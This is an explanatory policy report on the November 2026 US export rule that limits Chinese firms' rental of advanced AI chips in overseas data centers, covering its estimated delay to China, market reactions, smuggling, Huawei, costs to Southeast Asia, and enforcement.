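An American developer that stores its weights in a foreign data center now has few published export-control standards to meet. The Diffusion Rule would have let it send covered weights to companies based in allied countries without a license, but only if the weights were kept in a facility that met BIS's baseline security requirements. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes strict security for advanced models held abroad as one of the rule's two main aims. The November 2026 rule removed this license exception and the validated end-user program, which had its own security conditions.

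The remaining controls mostly cover hardware and tenants. WilmerHale reads the new data center control as also applying to American companies abroad. The control protects against certain customers, but it doesn't require a company to encrypt its own weights, limit outgoing data or vet the guards.

BIS can set stricter security terms through individual licenses. These matter most in the Gulf, where exporters need a license to send controlled chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licenses for large chip shipments to the Emirates after agreeing to updated safeguards. The same month, the Commerce Department approved sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

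The detailed terms of these approvals are not public, so outsiders can't tell which of the attackers RAND describes they are meant to stop. If Holland & Knight is right about the exception for preapproved entities in the Emirates, the conditions for preapproval may matter more there than anything in the published regulations.

A license binds the companies that receive the chips, but it can't stop the host government from searching a data center or giving orders to the local staff. Governments can make promises to each other about such actions. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies also signed a security agreement they had developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The United States could threaten to cut off future chips if a government broke such a promise, but that government would still have any weights it had already copied.

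American companies are exempt from the destination-based license requirement for Malaysia, so there may be no license to which BIS could attach conditions. An American cloud company could fill a data center in Johor with 10,000 controlled chips and run an unpublished frontier model on them. If the company stayed within the limit on restricted tenants, BIS would receive monthly reports about the hardware, but the exemption would not set a security standard for the model.

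## What would closing the rental route change, and at what cost?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter that favors the November 2026 rule and calls it a landmark, estimates that the rule would add about six months to the US lead over China in computing power if it is enforced. Some critics expect Chinese companies to turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, while others think the United States is giving up leverage. Critics also point to the cost for Southeast Asia and to how few inspectors BIS has.

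### How the six-month estimate works

ChinaTalk measures the delay in months. If the rule means Chinese companies reach a certain amount of computing power in June instead of March, the delay is three months. Its model counts chips in China and chips rented abroad, but only in clusters of more than 2,000, since training the most advanced AI models takes large clusters.

A simplified calculation shows how a loss of chips becomes a loss of time. Rented clusters provide about a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk counts. Suppose that the total would grow by 50 percent a year and that the rule removed every rented cluster at once. Two-thirds would remain, and it would take a year of growth to get back to the starting level:

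2/3 × 1.5 = 1

The delay in this case is twelve months. If the total doubled every year instead, the delay would be about seven months, because China loses less time when its other supplies grow faster.

The most important number in ChinaTalk's model is the share of rented computing power that the rule stops, since no rule stops every rental. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds a bit more than a month to China's delay by the end of 2028. Stopping 20 percent would delay China by a little over two months, and a six-month delay would require stopping roughly 55 percent. Uncertainty about this share accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

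The exception for recommender systems could lower the share considerably. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor with Chinese tenants, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which uses computing power both to recommend videos and to develop AI models. If BIS accepted a broad claim that the chips were for recommendations, Chinese companies could keep using much of the capacity in Johor. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said on ChinaTalk's podcast that the exception could become a very large loophole.

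The effect of closing the route also depends on which licenses BIS grants. It expects about a hundred more applications a year and has not listed the factors it will consider. One precedent suggests it will be strict. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House of Representatives disclosure on 19 November. Those chips would have roughly doubled the computing power Chinese companies have abroad. BIS returned all the applications without action.

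The estimate is about computing power, and ChinaTalk expects the gap between models to be narrower. Chinese developers can copy methods already shown to work, and they can distill or steal American models. The Wall Street Journal article in Mint also gives a six-month figure, but that is researchers' estimate of how far Chinese models already trail American ones. The two figures measure different things and can't be added to get a twelve-month lead.

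### What happened in the first weeks

Some companies acted before the rule came out. In early November the American cloud company Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk. Around the same time, Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That limit resembles BIS's disputed 50 percent test, although "business" may mean revenue, while BIS counts computing power. Under Nvidia's limit, an operator with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times what the November 2026 rule allows without a license.

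Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad in the same weeks. It is unclear how much they secured. Contracts they signed in time will help them little under the rule, because operators that already had large Chinese tenants also need a license by 17 February 2027.

On 20 November, the day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the Dubai data center company Damac withdrew from a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier, giving up its deposit. A person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia chips. Damac did not comment, so the link to the rule is inferred from the timing.

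Moonshot AI scrapped a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to a report by The Information cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article in The Business Times. Moonshot has also increased its efforts to rent in Europe, where the rule's limit on restricted tenants still applies.

By 26 November, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers about the halt, according to *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. It went further than the rule, which still lets suppliers ship to these countries with a license. An executive at a cloud provider told the newspaper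 that nobody knew how to apply for one during the 90-day period. BIS issued guidance on 1 December, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), which uses the US government's term "superintelligence" for AI.

#### Delays to Chinese models

Most claims about the effects on Chinese models are still forecasts. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations, cited by The Business Times, said the company would expect that interval to grow to twelve months or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. The person thought Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027, and said that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall.

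This resembles ChinaTalk's six-month estimate but doesn't confirm it. The source described a total cutoff for one company that is especially dependent on foreign rentals, while ChinaTalk's estimate covers all of China and assumes that many rentals continue. The source, an anonymous insider, may also want to lower expectations for the next model or give the company an excuse for missing them.

Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but was already behind schedule. One of Reuters' sources blamed part of the delay on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three to four times its size.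 If that claim is right, better model design can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expects the two American measures to affect different stages of development. He told VOA that the safeguards against distillation mostly affect post-training, which refines a finished model for particular tasks and produces the smaller releases between flagship models. Limits on rented computing power affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. If he is right, the next few months of Chinese releases will provide little evidence of whether the rental limits work.

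### More smuggling

Companies that can't rent chips may buy smuggled ones. Traders in China were stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips before the rule came out because they expected a crackdown, according to two people cited by The Business Times. Procurement records show that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October, although it is on the Entity List.

Chips that Chinese customers can no longer rent could also be smuggled into China. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear from the US government's view and smuggle their chips into the country. The new license requirement for shipments to Malaysia comes too late to keep those chips out of the region. Smuggling would be worse for the United States than the rental it replaced, because nobody can recall a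 smuggled chip.

But smuggling would have to grow enormously to replace all the rentals. The Institute for Progress estimates that China rents slightly more computing power abroad than it has from smuggled chips, so smugglers would have to bring in about as much again as they have so far, while more inspectors were looking for it. Most of the visible Chinese-rented capacity is at three large sites in Johor, where removing thousands of racks would be hard to hide and the owners would lose their supply of new chips. Some shift to smuggling is likely, mainly from small operators, but it would probably offset only part of the computing power that the rule takes away.

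### A faster move to Chinese chips

Cutting off Nvidia chips also gives Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei, whose Ascend processors are among China's main alternatives. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to The Business Times. Zhipu and DeepSeek have already been working with Huawei.

In the short run, Chinese factories can't make enough chips to replace the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even if Huawei's 2026 output matched the Institute for Progress's high estimate and all of it went to those companies, it would replace only about a third of what they rent. Beijing was promoting domestic chips long before the rule, but Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's for their flagship models because they worked better. Rentals were therefore probably not the only thing holding Huawei back.

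The objection is more convincing on the question of experience. Training a large model on unfamiliar chips requires new software, and engineers find many of the faults only during long training runs. A developer that can rent Blackwell chips has little reason to put up with this, but one that can't will help Huawei fix the problems, which will benefit other Chinese companies. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

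The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to use chips they design themselves and have made abroad instead of Nvidia's. It removes a procedure that let foreign foundries and packaging companies clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a license, and the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. Nobody has published an estimate of how much computing power China will lose as a result, and ChinaTalk's model does not include this loss.

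Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen at first, but the move to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. If so, whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years matter. Someone who expects AI to become decisive for military power by 2028 would accept a stronger Huawei in 2032 in order to delay China by six months. The longer someone expects the competition to last, the more reason they have to worry about Huawei.

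### Giving up a switch

A Chinese company that trains its models in Johor depends on a rented data center and American-designed chips, so the United States can threaten to cut it off. If the United States forbids the rental, the company finds other chips and the United States loses that leverage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a related argument that selling chips to Chinese companies would increase their dependence on American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but it may still be right.

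Chinese customers seem to have been willing to depend on rented computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), they reserved it in Southeast Asia under five- to seven-year contracts. Some operators included clauses that let them cut off service if US export controls changed, according to the Wall Street Journal.

Until November 2026, however, the power to cut off a Chinese tenant lay mostly with the providers. Washington could pressure a company like Oracle, but it had no undisputed legal power over an ordinary rental by a Malaysian company. The new rule arguably gives the government the power that this argument assumes it already had, because BIS can license a tenant on conditions and revoke the license later. The United States loses this leverage only if BIS refuses nearly every application, as data centers in the region expect.

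The threat of a cutoff is also more effective against some uses than others. A cutoff immediately stops a company from using rented chips to answer its users' questions. But a company that trains models on rented chips can keep a copy of the weights, so a cutoff in the third year of a contract doesn't affect the models it trained in the first two. The leverage argument therefore supports licensing some rented inference much more strongly than it supports licensing large training runs.

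#### China's own leverage

On 17 November, the day after the rule came out, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and called for talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, quotes its promise to "safeguard its sovereignty, security and development interests," which includes no specific measure. The ministry also said the rule went against agreements between Trump and Xi. It had an interest in sounding firm because the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen two days later and their countries' trade truce was due to expire in January.

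The rule took effect on the day of the planned meeting. BIS was still explaining how to comply with it on 1 December, so the summit had evidently not led Washington to withdraw it by then. But because BIS decides on licenses case by case, the government could still offer to approve more of them in a trade deal without changing the rule.

### Who pays in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data center and cloud projects accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35 percent, of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. In the same article, Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, said that investors had become more selective but had not fled Johor, and that projects depending heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find money.

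A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data center project thought that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen." But he also said that operators sometimes contracted for far more electricity than they needed, to lock in the price, and set aside half of it for Chinese clients they expected to have later. Some of the lost capacity might therefore never have been built anyway.

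The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates a much lower national cost. In its worst case, data centers are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, which would lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so it could absorb this, but a small operator with one large Chinese tenant might not survive.

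Its lenders could lose money too. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's advice to AI companies and lenders, warns that licensing can affect a project's revenue and the value of its collateral. Some bankers for Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to lease chips to ByteDance, have already stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal, according to CNA.

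Aolani wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its customers by the middle of 2027, and it signed up the San Francisco company FriendliAI in September. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Wall Street Journal that only American companies could match the demand that Chinese ones had provided. People in the industry expect operators to cut prices to attract American customers. If they do, the rule will give American developers cheaper computing power as well as weaker competitors.

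American cloud companies also benefit because they are exempt from the license requirement for shipments to Malaysia, while a Malaysian company needs a license even if it has no Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a two-tier market. A supporter of the rule could reasonably argue that BIS can obtain records from an American company more easily, and that the American company still needs a license to serve large Chinese tenants. Even so, the rule burdens the Malaysian company because of its nationality rather than anything its tenants do.

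#### How Malaysia and Singapore responded

Neither government has challenged the rule. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centers on 18 November to comply with it and asked Washington to clarify how licensing would work. He also said he had received no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had reexported chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. After BIS put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, his ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host or serve them.

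Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that the country would comply and played down the effects, pointing out that Western companies dominate its large cloud data centers. He has a reason to reassure investors, and the smaller number of AI sites built for Chinese tenants could still suffer serious losses.

Singapore's ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the rule and asking the United States how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to chips, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. An arrangement for trusted companies could remove much of the disadvantage for local operators without restoring access for restricted companies. The United States had not publicly offered one by early December.

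### Can BIS check foreign data centers?

BIS had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025. One of them, in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia, where Malaysia alone has approved 117 data center projects. The total number of officers abroad is due to reach 20 by the end of 2026, with new officers in Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Wall Street Journal. It could rise to 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the president's budget request.

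Twenty officers may be enough to visit the most important sites, since so much of the visible Chinese-rented capacity is in three places. Data centers usually let the officers in to avoid being blacklisted. But officers can be misled even about hardware. In December 2025 an officer went to a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on Nvidia servers and, according to an indictment, saw dummies with stickers peeled off the real ones. Prosecutors in the case, which is ongoing, say the company involved had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

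Checking a rental is harder, because the servers are genuine and in the right place. The officer needs to see contracts and ownership records, and the host government may not have them either. Johari said Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, in a written reply reported on 24 November in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Malaysia plans to make operators disclose their controlled chips, but doesn't expect to introduce its data center bill in parliament until 2027. An analyst at the Malaysian research firm MBSB said most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

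Governments also have to share what they find. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said her government began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and realized only around June that BIS was interested in the same company. She added that Singapore had received very little help from Supermicro, the American company it believes was involved in the server sales. Singapore has a reputation to defend, but four months of parallel investigations suggest that two friendly governments had trouble coordinating even on a major case.

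BIS is addressing the staff shortage by making suppliers do much of the checking. But suppliers have little leverage over operators that already have all the chips they need, so BIS would need investigators to find those operators and put them on the Entity List.

The rule's supporters agree that it needs enforcement but disagree about how much. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told the Wall Street Journal that the rule would still be a big shift with "at least half-hearted enforcement". Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, said in the Hindustan Times article *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that everything would depend on enforcement, and added that Washington might have to look at other countries later.

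Political support could also weaken. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November in a scandal involving Alice Huang (no relation), the former chief executive of Megaspeed. Fedasiuk thinks the affair made the government much more willing to act. But President Trump pressured the board, and Huang was back in his job eleven days after resigning. ChinaTalk considers it uncertain whether the Commerce Department will now enforce the rule. The Financial Times' sources saw little sign that Nvidia itself would hold back, and the company ordered its halt on shipments to Southeast Asia the same week Huang returned.
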